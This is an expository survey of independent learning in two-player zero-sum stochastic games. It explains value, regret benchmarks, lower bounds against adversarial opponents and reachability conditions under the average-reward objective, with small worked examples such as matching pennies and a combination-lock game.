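# Independent learning in two-player zero-sum stochastic games: regret guarantees without a model, and their limits

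## Stochastic games, independent learners and regret

A stochastic game, or Markov game, models repeated conflict in an environment that changes as the players act. Two players meet in one of several states. Each picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and the two actions together determine a payoff and the probabilities of the next state. In the zero-sum version, one player's gain is the other's loss. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the model. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) brought it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The standard theory in that field had assumed a single adaptive agent and treated all others as part of a fixed environment.

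Researchers have since studied a practical version of the problem, in which a program, the learner, controls one player. At the start, it knows neither the payoffs nor the transition probabilities, and the opponent shares nothing with it. The learner will lose something while it learns how the game works, and researchers try to determine how much.

### From one round to many states

The simplest case is a matrix game, which has one round and no states. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the learner gets 1 if the two sides match and 0 if they differ. If the learner shows heads with probability p, it averages p against an opponent who always shows heads and 1 − p against one who always shows tails. An opponent who knows p can therefore hold the learner to the smaller of these averages. This minimum is largest at p = 1/2, which guarantees the learner an average of 1/2.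 If the opponent also shows heads with probability 1/2, the learner averages exactly 1/2 whatever it does.

So the most the learner can guarantee equals the least the opponent can hold it to. This common number is the value of the game, and the minimax theorem shows that every finite matrix game has one. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, trace the theorem back to von Neumann. The two fair coins form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. For bigger matrices, a linear program finds the value and the optimal probabilities.

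A stochastic game has a matrix game in each of its S states, with A actions for the learner and B for the opponent. When the players choose a and b in state s, the learner receives a reward r(s, a, b) between 0 and 1, and play moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). If there is only one state, the players repeat the same matrix game. If B = 1, the opponent has no choices and the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual one-player model of reinforcement learning.

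A game with two states, X and Y, is small enough to solve by hand. In X the players play matching pennies, and a mismatch sends them to Y, where their actions have no effect until a random transition returns them to X.

| State | Sides shown | Payoff to the learner | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | same | 1 | X |
| X | different | 0 | Y |
| Y | any | 0 | X with probability 1/2, otherwise Y |

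A mismatch therefore costs the learner twice, once in the missed payoff and again in the time it spends in Y.

A Markov policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, regardless of how play reached that state. In the two-state game, the learner's Markov policy is a single number, the probability of showing heads in X. A history-dependent policy can use everything that happened before, and a learner has to allow for an opponent who uses one.

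The randomness in these policies matters when players move at the same time. In an MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal, and the same holds in games where the players take turns. With simultaneous moves, a deterministic policy can do very badly, as Littman showed with a simplified two-player soccer game. It was played on a four-by-five grid, and a defender who guessed the attacker's next move could block it indefinitely. Littman trained some policies with ordinary Q-learning, which settles on one action per state, and others with minimax-Q, a variant that can randomise. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies had won more than 99% of their games against a random opponent, but they won none against their challengers. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%, short of the 50% that a fair game allows.

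### Three objectives, and the example solved

Objectives in the literature differ in how they add up payoffs over time, but they all use the same two quantities. The value V(s) is what the learner can guarantee from state s onward. The Q-value Q(s, a, b) is the immediate payoff for the pair (a, b) plus the expected value of the state that follows. Shapley showed that V(s) is the value of an ordinary matrix game with entries Q(s, a, b). Because these entries already account for future payoffs, each state can be treated as a one-round problem.

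In the episodic objective, play restarts after every H steps, for K episodes and T = KH steps in all. We compute the value of each state backwards from the end of an episode. With one step left, X is worth 1/2 and Y is worth 0. With two steps left, a match in X gives 1 + 1/2 and a mismatch gives 0 + 0, so fair coins make X worth 3/4. Y is then worth 1/4, the average of 1/2 and 0. In general, with n steps left, X is worth (n + 1)/4 and Y is worth (n − 1)/4.

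The discounted objective has no restarts and multiplies a payoff t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Littman interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after each move, which means play lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This average is called the effective horizon M. When γ = 0.9, M is 10 steps, and the two-state game has V(X) = 2.75 and V(Y) = 2.25.

Shapley's method for finding such numbers starts from any guess, solves the matrix game in each state and uses the results as the next guess. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) explains this as backward induction from an imagined last stage. Starting from zeros, the first round gives 0.5 for X and 0 for Y, the second gives 0.725 and 0.225, and the third gives 0.9275 and 0.4275. Every round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, because the discount shrinks any error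 in the guess by the factor γ. Shapley also proved that in every discounted game both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state.

Under the average-reward objective, play never restarts and the goal is a high long-run mean payoff per step, so a payoff in the far future counts as much as one now. This is the hardest of the three objectives to handle. Littman pointed out that without discounting some games have no optimal strategy, because it is always better to put off a risky action a little longer. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, nevertheless proved that every finite game has a value in this sense. Attia and Oliu-Barton describe it as the limit of the per-step discounted values as γ approaches 1. In the two-state game, (1 − γ)V(X) is 0.275 at γ = 0.9 and 0.2525 at γ = 0.99, and it converges to 0.25.

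In general that limit can depend on where play starts. If the opponent can never shut the learner out of any state, it does not, and the game has a single value J*. Along with J* comes the bias function h*, which measures how much more the learner collects in total by starting in one state than in another. Cravic, Gast and Gaujal (2023), in *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective*, give the equations that link the two. For the two-state game, where both players flip fair coins in X, they read:

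J* + h*(X) = ½ (1 + h*(X)) + ½ h*(Y)

J* + h*(Y) = ½ h*(X) + ½ h*(Y)

With d = h*(X) − h*(Y), the equation for Y gives J* = d/2 and the one for X gives J* = 1/2 − d/2, so d = 1/2 and J* = 1/4. A direct calculation gives the same value. Under fair coins, play leaves each state with probability 1/2 at every step, so it spends equal time in both. The average payoff is 1/2 per visit to X and 0 per visit to Y, which gives 1/4 overall.

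The span of h*, written sp(h*), is the largest difference between its values, here 1/2. When the span is large, one bad move can lose a lot of reward, and Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) note in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* that such games are hard to learn for this reason. The span never exceeds the diameter D, the largest expected time to get from one state to another when the learner tries to get there and the opponent plays the worst fixed policy. The expected time from Y to X is 2 steps whatever the players do. To get from X to Y, the learner needs a mismatch. The opponent delays this most by choosing its action with a fair coin, since any bias makes mismatches easier to produce, and the expected time is then also 2 steps. So D = 2.

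### Regret

Regret measures how much a learner loses while learning. In the average-reward setting, it is J*·T minus the total reward the learner received in T steps. Over 1,000 steps of the two-state game, J*·T is 250, so a learner that receives 230 has a regret of 20. In the episodic setting, regret is the sum over episodes of the gap between the value of the starting state and the expected payoff of the policies the two players used.

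This measure is called Nash-value regret because it compares the learner's reward with what the learner could guarantee against the worst opponent. It can be negative. If both the learner and the opponent always show heads, the game stays in X for all 1,000 steps, and the learner earns 1,000 and has a regret of −750. If the opponent always shows tails instead, the same learner earns nothing and has a regret of 250. Nash-value regret is the usual measure because *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) showed that achieving low regret under a more demanding measure can take exponentially long.

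The most important feature of a regret bound is how it grows with T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average regret per step does not go to zero. If it grows more slowly, the average does go to zero, and the exponent determines how fast. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, a regret of √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per step. A regret of T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 0.01 per step, and T^(3/4) is about 31,600, or 0.03 per step. In a game worth 0.25 per step, these averages are 0.4%, 4% and about 13% of the game's value.

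Õ(·) denotes an upper bound that omits constants and logarithms, and Ω(·) denotes a lower bound, meaning that every algorithm loses at least that much in some game. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives a lower bound of Ω(√(H²SAT)) for episodic MDPs. An MDP is a game whose opponent has no influence, so the bound also applies to stochastic games, and no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T in every game.

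### What the learner sees, and two meanings of "decentralised"

After each step the learner sees its own payoff and the next state. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, call the setting informed if the learner also sees the opponent's action and uninformed if it does not; Tian and colleagues call the uninformed case an "unknown" game. Hidden actions are common in practice. For example, radio transmitters that share a channel choose simultaneously without knowing each other's choices (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*).

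In the two-state game, hiding the opponent's action makes no difference, because the learner can infer it from its own action and the payoff. This changes if the opponent has a third action that pays the same as heads but moves play to Y half the time even after a match. A learner that shows heads, receives 1 and stays in X cannot tell whether the opponent played heads or the third action, so it cannot keep separate counts for the two. Tian and colleagues conclude more generally that a learner that doesn't see the opponent's actions cannot recover the transition probabilities, however many episodes it plays.

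"Decentralised" has two meanings in this literature. Cravic and colleagues use it for one learner that controls one player and faces an arbitrary opponent, who may be foolish, hostile or constantly changing. Wei and colleagues call this setting "online", and use "offline" when one program controls both sides to compute an equilibrium. The guarantee in the online setting is a bound on regret. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026), for example, player 1 repeatedly draws a game from its current beliefs and plays an equilibrium policy for that game. The proof of the bound relies only on player 1 using this method, so player 2 can do anything.

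In *V-Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) use the word differently, to mean that every player runs its own algorithm on its own actions and rewards, with no central controller. The question is then usually whether the players reach an equilibrium together. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, prove such a result for players who respond only to the payoffs they observe. In the most restrictive setting that Ozdaglar and colleagues consider, a player may not even know that it has an opponent.

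A regret bound that holds against every opponent also holds when both players use the same algorithm. However, a proof that two matched algorithms converge when they play each other does not guarantee how well either performs against a different opponent.

### Estimating the game, and erring on the high side

A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities, computes a good policy for the estimated game and plays it. A model-free learner updates its value estimates directly, without estimating the transition probabilities. For the two-state game, a full model has 16 transition probabilities (two next states for each of eight combinations of state and actions), a table of Q-values has 8 numbers, and a table of state values has 2. Ozdaglar and colleagues use "model-based" differently, for players who are told the payoffs and transition probabilities in advance. In the work on regret,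 players aren't told these, and the term refers only to what the learner estimates.

Both kinds of learner must try actions they know little about. The standard way to ensure this is optimism, which means acting on estimates deliberately kept above the true values. In the Q-learning algorithm of Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, every estimate starts at the highest possible total payoff, and every update adds a bonus that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits. An action with a high estimate is then either good or poorly explored, so trying it either earns a high payoff or lowers the estimate. The older method of following the current estimates and occasionally acting at random can take exponentially many episodes. With γ = 0.9 in the two-state game, an optimistic learner would start every Q-value at 10, the most that payoffs of at most 1 can add up to. The true values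 in X are 3.475 for a match and 2.025 for a mismatch, and the estimates fall towards them as the learner gathers data.

In a game, optimism applies to the unknown payoffs and transitions but not to the opponent. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues picks the most favourable game that fits the data, then the policy that does best in that game against a worst-case opponent.

Designing such a learner raises five questions, and each answer limits the next. The first is which benchmark to compare its reward against, since the benchmark should be both meaningful and achievable. The second is whether the game lets the learner recover from an early mistake, whatever the opponent does. The third is whether to build a model, which depends on how much memory and computation the learner saves without one and how much regret it adds. The fourth is what the learner can still guarantee if the opponent's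 actions are hidden, and whether that includes the square-root rate. The last is where the two players' strategies end up if the opponent is also learning.

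## Choosing a benchmark the learner can reach

Low regret means little if the benchmark is low. To have low regret against a high benchmark, a learner must detect and exploit the opponent's mistakes. In a stochastic game that can take an impractical number of episodes, so most of this literature uses a lower benchmark, the Nash value.

### External, empirical and Nash-value regret

In episode k, the learner commits to a Markov policy μₖ and the opponent to a Markov policy νₖ. We assume that every episode starts in the same state, and V(μ, ν) denotes the learner's expected total payoff in one episode under μ and ν. Over K episodes, the learner earns Σₖ V(μₖ, νₖ) in expectation. Each kind of regret is a different benchmark minus this sum.

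External regret uses the best single policy chosen in hindsight, with the opponent's policies left exactly as they were:

external regret = max over μ of Σₖ V(μ, νₖ) − Σₖ V(μₖ, νₖ)

Nash-value regret, as before, uses the value V* of the starting state:

Nash-value regret = K·V* − Σₖ V(μₖ, νₖ)

Liu and colleagues introduced a benchmark between these two in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*. It comes from the same backward induction as V*, except that in each state the opponent may use only the action probabilities it actually used there in one of the K episodes. The empirical value W(s) of a state s is

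W(s) = max over x, min over ν in {ν₁(s), …, ν_K(s)}, of the expected value of r(s, a, b) + W(s′)

where the learner draws a from x, the opponent draws b from ν, and W is 0 after the last step. Empirical Nash-value regret is K times the starting state's W, minus the same sum as before. If the minimum ran over all the opponent's mixed actions, W would equal V*.

Nash-value regret never exceeds empirical Nash-value regret, which never exceeds external regret. All three subtract the learner's reward from different benchmarks, so comparing the benchmarks is enough to show this.

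- **V* ≤ W.** At the last step, the opponent in the definition of W has fewer options than in the definition of V*, so its minimum cannot be lower. One step earlier it again has fewer options, and the values that follow are at least as high. The same argument works back to the start.
- **K·W ≤ the external benchmark.** Let μ′ be the policy that plays the maximising x in every state. At the last step, μ′ earns at least W(s) against any νₖ, because νₖ(s) is one of the options in the minimum. Working backwards, V(μ′, νₖ) ≥ W at the start, for every k. Summing over k shows that μ′ alone earns at least K·W, and the best policy in hindsight earns at least as much as μ′.

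Liu and colleagues add that empirical and external regret coincide when the opponent never changes its policy.

Matching pennies shows how far apart the benchmarks can be. Suppose each episode is one round and the opponent shows heads with probability 0.9 in half the episodes and 0.6 in the other half. The best fixed policy is to show heads every time, which earns the average of 0.9 and 0.6, so the external benchmark is 0.75 per episode. For the empirical benchmark, a learner who shows heads with probability p earns 0.1 + 0.8p against the first policy and 0.4 + 0.2p against the second. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 1, where it equals 0.6. The Nash benchmark is 0.5, whatever the opponent did. Over 1,000 episodes, the same learner therefore gets three quite different grades:

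| Learner | Expected earnings | External regret | Empirical Nash-value regret | Nash-value regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 750 | 0 | −150 | −250 |
| Fair coin | 500 | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| Always tails | 250 | 500 | 350 | 250 |

With more than one state, the empirical benchmark can be based on a tougher opponent than any the learner faced. Suppose an episode consists of two rounds of matching pennies, where the learner earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The opponent shows heads with probability 0.9 in one round and 0.6 in the other, swapping the two between episodes. A learner who always shows heads earns 1.5 on average in every episode. The empirical benchmark is 1.2 because it uses 0.6 for both rounds, a combination the opponent never played.

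### Why external regret is out of reach

In a repeated matrix game, standard algorithms keep external regret to the order of √K against any opponent. Keeping regret low becomes difficult when the opponent can influence the next state.

Tian and colleagues proved this with a game that works like a combination lock. The lock has a secret code of H binary digits that stays the same in every episode. At each step the learner is in one of two states, labelled 0 and 1. One state is on track and the other is off track, and before each episode the opponent flips a coin for every step to decide which is which. To stay on track, the learner must play its state's label if the current digit of the code is 0 and the other label if it is 1. One wrong action puts it off track until the episode ends. The only payoff comes at the end, and it is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if the learner is on track and 1/2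 − ε if it is not.

Each episode starts with the learner off track with probability 1/2. A learner who knows the code therefore averages 1/2, and one who plays a wrong code averages 1/2 − ε. The winning rule depends only on the code and the current label, so it is a single Markov policy, and external regret compares the learner with it.

A learner who does not know the code can learn about it only from the final payoff, which is a noisy signal about one of the 2^H possible codes. The sequence of labels carries no information about the code, because the opponent's coins make the next label 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the learner does. Finding the code is as hard as a bandit problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among 2^H options with unknown average payoffs, where one option is slightly better than the rest.

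The opponent needs just four actions to run the lock. Two of them ignore the learner's action and either keep the label or switch it. The other two make the next label depend on the learner's action, in one direction or the other. By choosing ε small enough that K episodes cannot reliably reveal the right code, Tian and colleagues obtained the lower bound

external regret ≥ Ω(min{√(2^H·K), K})

for every learner, including learners who use the full history. The game has at most two states per step and two learner actions.

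With H = 20 there are 1,048,576 codes. Ignoring constants, the bound grows in proportion to K for the first million episodes or so, so the learner makes no real progress on its average loss during that time. The bound falls to 0.1 per episode after about 100 million episodes and to 0.01 after about 10 billion. At H = 40, the proportional phase alone lasts about a trillion episodes.

This theorem rules out a regret bound that is both sublinear in K and polynomial in H. Researchers sometimes summarise it as the impossibility of low external regret, but that is too broad. For any fixed H, √(2^H·K) grows like √K, so the theorem allows sublinear regret. Liu and colleagues point out that a learner can achieve this with a crude method, treating every deterministic Markov policy as one option in a bandit problem, which gives a regret of Õ(H√(A^(SH)·K)). The lock with H = 20 has about 2^40 such policies,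 or 1.1 trillion, so this guarantee beats the trivial bound HK only after about that many episodes.

The opponent gets this power from its control over the transitions. Tian and colleagues cite an algorithm for the case where the opponent can change the payoffs from episode to episode but not the transition probabilities. Its external regret is Õ(√(H³S²AK)), with no exponential term.

### Seeing the opponent's actions is not enough

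The lock works only if the opponent's actions are hidden. The opponent uses one pair of actions when the learner is on track and the other pair when it is off, so a learner that saw these actions could check after each step whether its last action was right. It would then find almost the whole code, one digit at a time, in a number of episodes proportional to H.

Informed learners also fail in other games. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows how to turn any partially observable MDP into a stochastic game. In a partially observable MDP, a single player never sees the true state, only a clue that depends on it. In the game, the clue becomes the visible state, and at every second step the opponent's action determines the next clue. Because the opponent remembers the whole episode, it can draw each clue with the same probability as in the original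 problem. Seeing the opponent's actions doesn't help the learner, because each action reveals only the next clue, which the learner was about to see anyway.

Some partially observable MDPs take exponentially many episodes to learn, and the corresponding games are just as hard. In a game with a constant number of states and actions, an opponent who plays the same history-dependent policy in every episode can force regret of Ω(min{K, 2^H}) against the best fixed Markov policy over K episodes of length H. If the opponent's fixed policy were Markov, the game would reduce to an ordinary MDP and this lower bound would not apply.

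The exponential lower bound returns when the opponent can switch among several Markov policies. In a second construction by Liu, Wang and Jin, the opponent draws one of H Markov policies at random before each episode without revealing which. The learner then faces a one-player problem whose rules change from episode to episode, and its regret is at least Ω(min{K, 2^H}/H). For H = 20, this is about 52,000 once K passes a million. The bound stops growing after that, so averaged over 100 million episodes it is about 0.0005 per episode.

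These results show that, in general, informed learners face the exponential hardness too. This corrects a remark by Liu and colleagues, who in their later 2026 paper on hidden actions contrast that setting with informed games, for which they consider sublinear external regret well established.

All of these bounds count episodes, so they hold for learners with unlimited computing power. Other researchers have studied how long the computation takes. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, related this question to learning parity with noise. In that problem, the learner must find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example consists of a random string and an extra bit that indicates whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, but this bit is wrong a fixed fraction of the time. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes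 on the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem.

Bai and colleagues constructed a game with two states and two actions per player in which the opponent's history-dependent policy encodes a parity. A polynomial-time algorithm for learning the best response to that opponent would also solve the problem of learning parity with noise. They showed that a polynomial-time learner with external regret of poly(S, H, A, B)·K^(1−δ), for some δ > 0, would solve the same problem, even if the opponent fixes a sequence of Markov policies in advance. This evidence is weaker than the bounds of Tian and colleagues in that it rests on the conjecture that learning parity with noise is computationally hard, and it does not rule out a slow algorithm that learns from few episodes.

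Liu, Wang and Jin showed that the computational obstacle remains even when the learner knows the transition probabilities and the opponent chooses from a known list of about H Markov policies, revealing its choice after each episode. If a polynomial-time learner could achieve regret polynomial in S, A and H and sublinear in K in this setting, randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP, which few complexity theorists believe is possible.

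### Opponents who reveal or repeat their policies

If computing time is not a constraint, a learner can achieve low external regret when the opponent reveals its whole policy νₖ at the end of each episode k. Liu, Wang and Jin studied this setting. Their algorithm, Optimistic Policy EXP3, keeps a weight on every policy in the class it competes with. After each episode, it uses νₖ and its current estimate of the transitions to compute what each policy would have earned, with a bonus for poorly explored transitions. It then raises the weights of the policies that would have done well.

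Unlike in the bandit approach, each episode gives information about every policy, not just the one the learner played. The regret therefore depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. Against the best Markov policy in hindsight, it is Õ(√(H⁴S²ABK)), even if the opponent's policies are history-dependent. With H = 20, two states, two learner actions and four opponent actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is smaller than the trivial bound HK after about 13,000 episodes, compared with about a trillion for the bandit approach. The algorithm still has to update a weight for each of the trillion policies after every episode, which is expected given the computational results.

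The learner can also compete with history-dependent policies if the opponent uses only a few different policies. Liu, Wang and Jin observed that the best history-dependent policy in hindsight is a best response to some mixture of the policies the opponent has played. So their second algorithm considers only best responses to such mixtures and adds new candidates whenever the opponent reveals a new policy. Its regret stays sublinear as long as the number of distinct opponent policies grows more slowly than √K.

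If the opponent's policies vary too much, the best history-dependent policy in hindsight becomes an unreasonable benchmark. Suppose a game has one state and two actions for each player, and the learner gets 1 if it matches the opponent at the last step and 0 otherwise. In every episode, the opponent plays a fresh random sequence of H bits, so no learner can average more than 1/2 per episode. But a history-dependent policy chosen in hindsight can identify the episode from the first H − 1 bits and play the matching last bit. With H = 20, there are 524,288 possible openings, so over 1,000 episodes almost every opening is unique. The hindsight policy earns nearly 1,000 and the learner about 500.

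### Opponents who react

External regret also becomes hard to interpret when the opponent reacts to the learner. Suppose that in matching pennies the learner earns 1 for each match, and the opponent always shows the opposite of the side the learner showed in the previous episode. Leaving aside the first episode, a learner who always shows heads faces only tails and earns 0. Always showing tails would have matched all of those tails, so the external regret over 1,000 episodes is 1,000. But if the learner had always shown tails, the opponent would have shown heads, and the learner would again have earned 0. The best fixed policy against this opponent is a fair coin, which earns 500 on average.

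Policy regret takes such reactions into account. Let fₖ be the rule by which the opponent chooses its policy in episode k, given the learner's policies up to and including that episode. Then

policy regret = max over μ of Σₖ V(μ, fₖ(μ, …, μ)) − Σₖ V(μₖ, fₖ(μ₁, …, μₖ))

In the example, the learner who always shows heads has a policy regret of 500. A learner who alternates between heads and tails wins every round against this opponent and has a policy regret of −500.

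The idea comes from the study of bandits, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, brought it to stochastic games. They pointed out that it generalises the Nash benchmark: against an opponent who always plays a best response to the learner's current policy, policy regret and Nash-value regret are the same. Their learner sees the opponent's actions, and their results depend on how the opponent reacts:

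| Opponent | Policy regret over K episodes |
|---|---|
| Remembers all the learner's past policies | Ω(K) |
| Ignores the learner, but changes policy between episodes | Exponential in H in the worst case |
| Reacts to the learner's current policy by a fixed but arbitrary rule | Ω(min{K, A^(SH)}) |
| Reacts to the learner's current policy by a fixed, consistent rule | Õ(H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BK)) |

The bound in the first row is linear because an opponent with unlimited memory can punish the learner forever for its choice in the first episode. An opponent that follows a fixed but arbitrary rule can react completely differently to two nearly identical policies, so the learner has to try every policy. A game with two states, two actions and H = 20 has 2^40 of them.

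If two learner policies agree in a certain state at a certain step, a consistent opponent plays the same way there against both. The learner then only has to learn how the opponent reacts to each of its actions in each state and step, which makes 80 reactions in the example. Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent would tend to behave consistently, since arbitrary reactions don't improve its own payoff. This seems plausible for an opponent who optimises state by state, but less so for one deliberately trying to confuse the learner.

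Another algorithm handles consistent opponents who react to the learner's last m policies. After the learner changes policy, such an opponent still reacts partly to the old ones, so the algorithm changes policy rarely and plays each new policy for m − 1 episodes before recording data. Its regret is still of order √K, but the bound gets worse as the rarest reachable state-action pair becomes rarer. Learning the opponent's policy after each episode made external regret manageable, but it brings no general benefit here, because it shows the learner how the opponent reacted to the policy it played, while policy regret depends on reactions to policies it did not play.

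Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, allow more general reactions in a simpler setting, a repeated matrix game. Part of their motivation comes from games that are not zero-sum, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In their version of the game, two players who both use tit-for-tat earn 0.6 each per round. If both always defect, they earn only 0.2 each, yet tit-for-tat is the strategy with linear external regret.

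Their benchmark is a strategy that can react to the history of play and change over time. They proved that regret can be sublinear only if the benchmark strategy's total change is sublinear in the number of rounds T and neither that strategy nor the opponents have perfect memory. They then gave an algorithm for opponents who also change slowly. It requires every player to react only to the last M rounds and to give each action some minimum probability, and it treats those M rounds as the state of a stochastic game. If Δ is the total change in the strategies of the opponents and the benchmark, average regret falls below ε after about Δ/ε⁴ rounds. This is 10,000Δ rounds for ε = 0.1 and 100 million Δ for ε = 0.01, so regret falls slowly even when the guarantee applies. The guarantee has not been extended to games with states of their own.

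*Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) restricts the game instead. It notes that, for stochastic games in general, no algorithm achieves low regret against k-adaptive opponents, its term for opponents who react only to a limited number of recent rounds. But if only the last m rounds affect the outcome of the current one, the learner can group the rounds into blocks of length n and treat each block as one round of a repeated game. This adds an error of m/n to the average regret, and the paper sets n to T^(1/4).

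### A benchmark that is too low

Lowering the benchmark below the Nash value also makes the problem easier. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, obtained regret of order √K for turn-based stochastic games. As Liu and colleagues explain, the benchmark in that result is the value of a game in which the opponent chooses its action after seeing the learner's action in the same state.

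If the players take turns, this is the right value. But if they move at the same time, the benchmark wrongly gives the opponent the advantage of seeing the learner's action first. In matching pennies, an opponent who sees the learner's coin can always show the other side, so the turn-based value is 0. Every learner then has zero or negative regret, even one who always shows the same side and loses every round. The benchmark is below the Nash value whenever the learner gains by randomising, so the √K bound of Appel and Kosoy did not settle what a learner can achieve against hidden simultaneous actions.

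### What Nash-value regret leaves out

Nash-value regret is the standard compromise. Keeping it low requires a sound defence, which a learner can achieve with polynomial resources against any opponent in an episodic game. But low regret does not require the learner to exploit a weak opponent. If the opponent in matching pennies always shows heads, a learner who keeps flipping a fair coin has zero Nash-value regret but earns only half the payoff it could have had.

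Liu, Wang and Jin illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The opponent plays rock in the first half of K games and paper in the second half. A learner who plays the equilibrium, each move with probability 1/3, averages 0 and has no Nash-value regret. The best fixed policy in hindsight is always playing paper, which wins the first half, ties the second, and averages 1/2. The empirical benchmark is 1/3, which the learner can guarantee against either rock or paper by playing paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3.

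Empirical Nash-value regret thus recovers part of what Nash-value regret ignores, and a learner can keep it to the order of √K even when the opponent's actions are hidden. However, the minimum in its definition gives every policy the opponent has used the same weight, however rarely it was used. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies always shows heads in 999 episodes and flips a fair coin in one. The external benchmark is 999.5 in total. That single episode lowers the empirical benchmark from 1 per episode to 0.5, the Nash value, so a learner who flips a fair coin in all 1,000 episodes again has no empirical Nash-value regret.

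## Checking that the game lets the learner recover from mistakes

In an episodic game, a mistake can hurt the learner only until the episode ends, because play then restarts. Under the average-reward objective, play never restarts, so a learner stuck in a bad state keeps falling behind J* until it gets out. If the opponent can keep it there, its Nash-value regret grows in proportion to T, whatever algorithm it uses. Regret guarantees in this setting therefore require a condition on the game that rules this out.

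### A trap

Suppose a game has two states, Fork and Trap. In Fork the learner receives 1/2 whatever the players do. One of the learner's two actions keeps play in Fork and the other moves it to Trap. A coin toss before the game decides which action does which, and the learner doesn't see the result. In Trap the learner receives 0, and the opponent chooses whether to keep play there or return it to Fork.

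A learner who knew the safe action would always play it and average 1/2. A learner who doesn't know it has no information at the first step, so averaged over the two versions of the game, it picks the wrong action with probability 1/2, however it chooses. If the opponent then always holds, the learner gets 1/2 once and 0 in the other T − 1 steps, which is a regret of (T − 1)/2. Even the best learner therefore has an average expected regret of (T − 1)/4, or about 250 over 1,000 steps, and every learner has at least this much expected regret in one of the two versions. Wei and colleagues justify their assumptions with the same argument, that early on the learner can't know which states to avoid.

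The result changes if Trap releases the learner with probability 1/20 at each step, whatever the opponent does. The learner then spends 20 steps there on average, which adds 10 to its regret, and afterwards it knows the safe action. Since it enters Trap with probability 1/2, its expected regret is at most 5, however long the game lasts.

### The reachability condition

The usual condition, which Cravic and colleagues also adopt, is that for every Markov policy ν of the opponent and every pair of states s and s′, the learner has a policy μ that takes play from s to s′ with positive probability. The diameter D, the worst-case travel time, is then finite.

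In the Trap game with random release, getting from Trap to Fork takes 20 steps and getting back takes 1, so D = 20. If the opponent can hold the learner forever, D is infinite.

The learner must be able to get from any state to any other whatever the opponent does, but the opponent doesn't need the same ability. Wei and colleagues also considered a weaker condition, that the two players can get from any state to any other if they cooperate. The original Trap game satisfies this condition because the opponent could release the learner, but every learner can still lose T/4. According to Wei and colleagues, a program that controls both players could still learn such a game efficiently.

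A designer who knows which transitions are possible can check the reachability condition without knowing their probabilities. The procedure, which follows directly from the definition, is:

1. Pick a target state and put all the other states in a set.
2. Remove a state from the set if, for every action of the opponent, the learner has some action that might take play out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states can be removed.

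In any state that remains, the opponent has an action that keeps play inside the set whatever the learner does, so it can keep the learner away from the target forever. The condition holds if the set is empty at the end for every target. In the two-state game with matching pennies, when Y is the target, the procedure removes X because the learner can mismatch either of the opponent's actions. When X is the target, it removes Y because play leaves Y at random. The game therefore passes. In the original Trap game, with Fork as the target, the opponent's holding action keeps play in Trap whichever action the learner takes, so Trap remains and the game fails.

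A slightly weaker condition also allows states, such as an opening position, that play eventually leaves for good no matter what the players do. Cravic and colleagues say this would complicate their proofs but not change their results. The one-player version of this weaker condition is called "weakly communicating", and *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) describes it as the weakest standard assumption that still allows efficient algorithms and sharp results.

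### A stronger condition, and what it buys

Wei and colleagues also studied a stronger condition, in which the expected time between any two states is at most D for every pair of Markov policies, not just when the learner is trying to travel. Play then keeps visiting every state even if both players act foolishly. This rules out some very simple games. In the two-state game, play never leaves X if both players always show heads, so the stronger condition fails even though D = 2 under the usual one. With one player, the stronger condition is known as ergodicity, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) points out that every ergodic MDP has a finite diameter, but not every MDP with a finite diameter is ergodic.

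Under the stronger condition, the same algorithm has a regret bound of order √T instead of T^(2/3). The proof needs a limit on how much better one state can be than another under the policies the two players actually use. The weaker condition gives this limit only when the opponent responds well to the learner, which a real opponent may not do. The stronger condition may not be necessary, though. *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar, 2021) proves a √T bound under the weaker condition, but for regret averaged over a prior distribution of games, which doesn't guarantee the same rate in every game.

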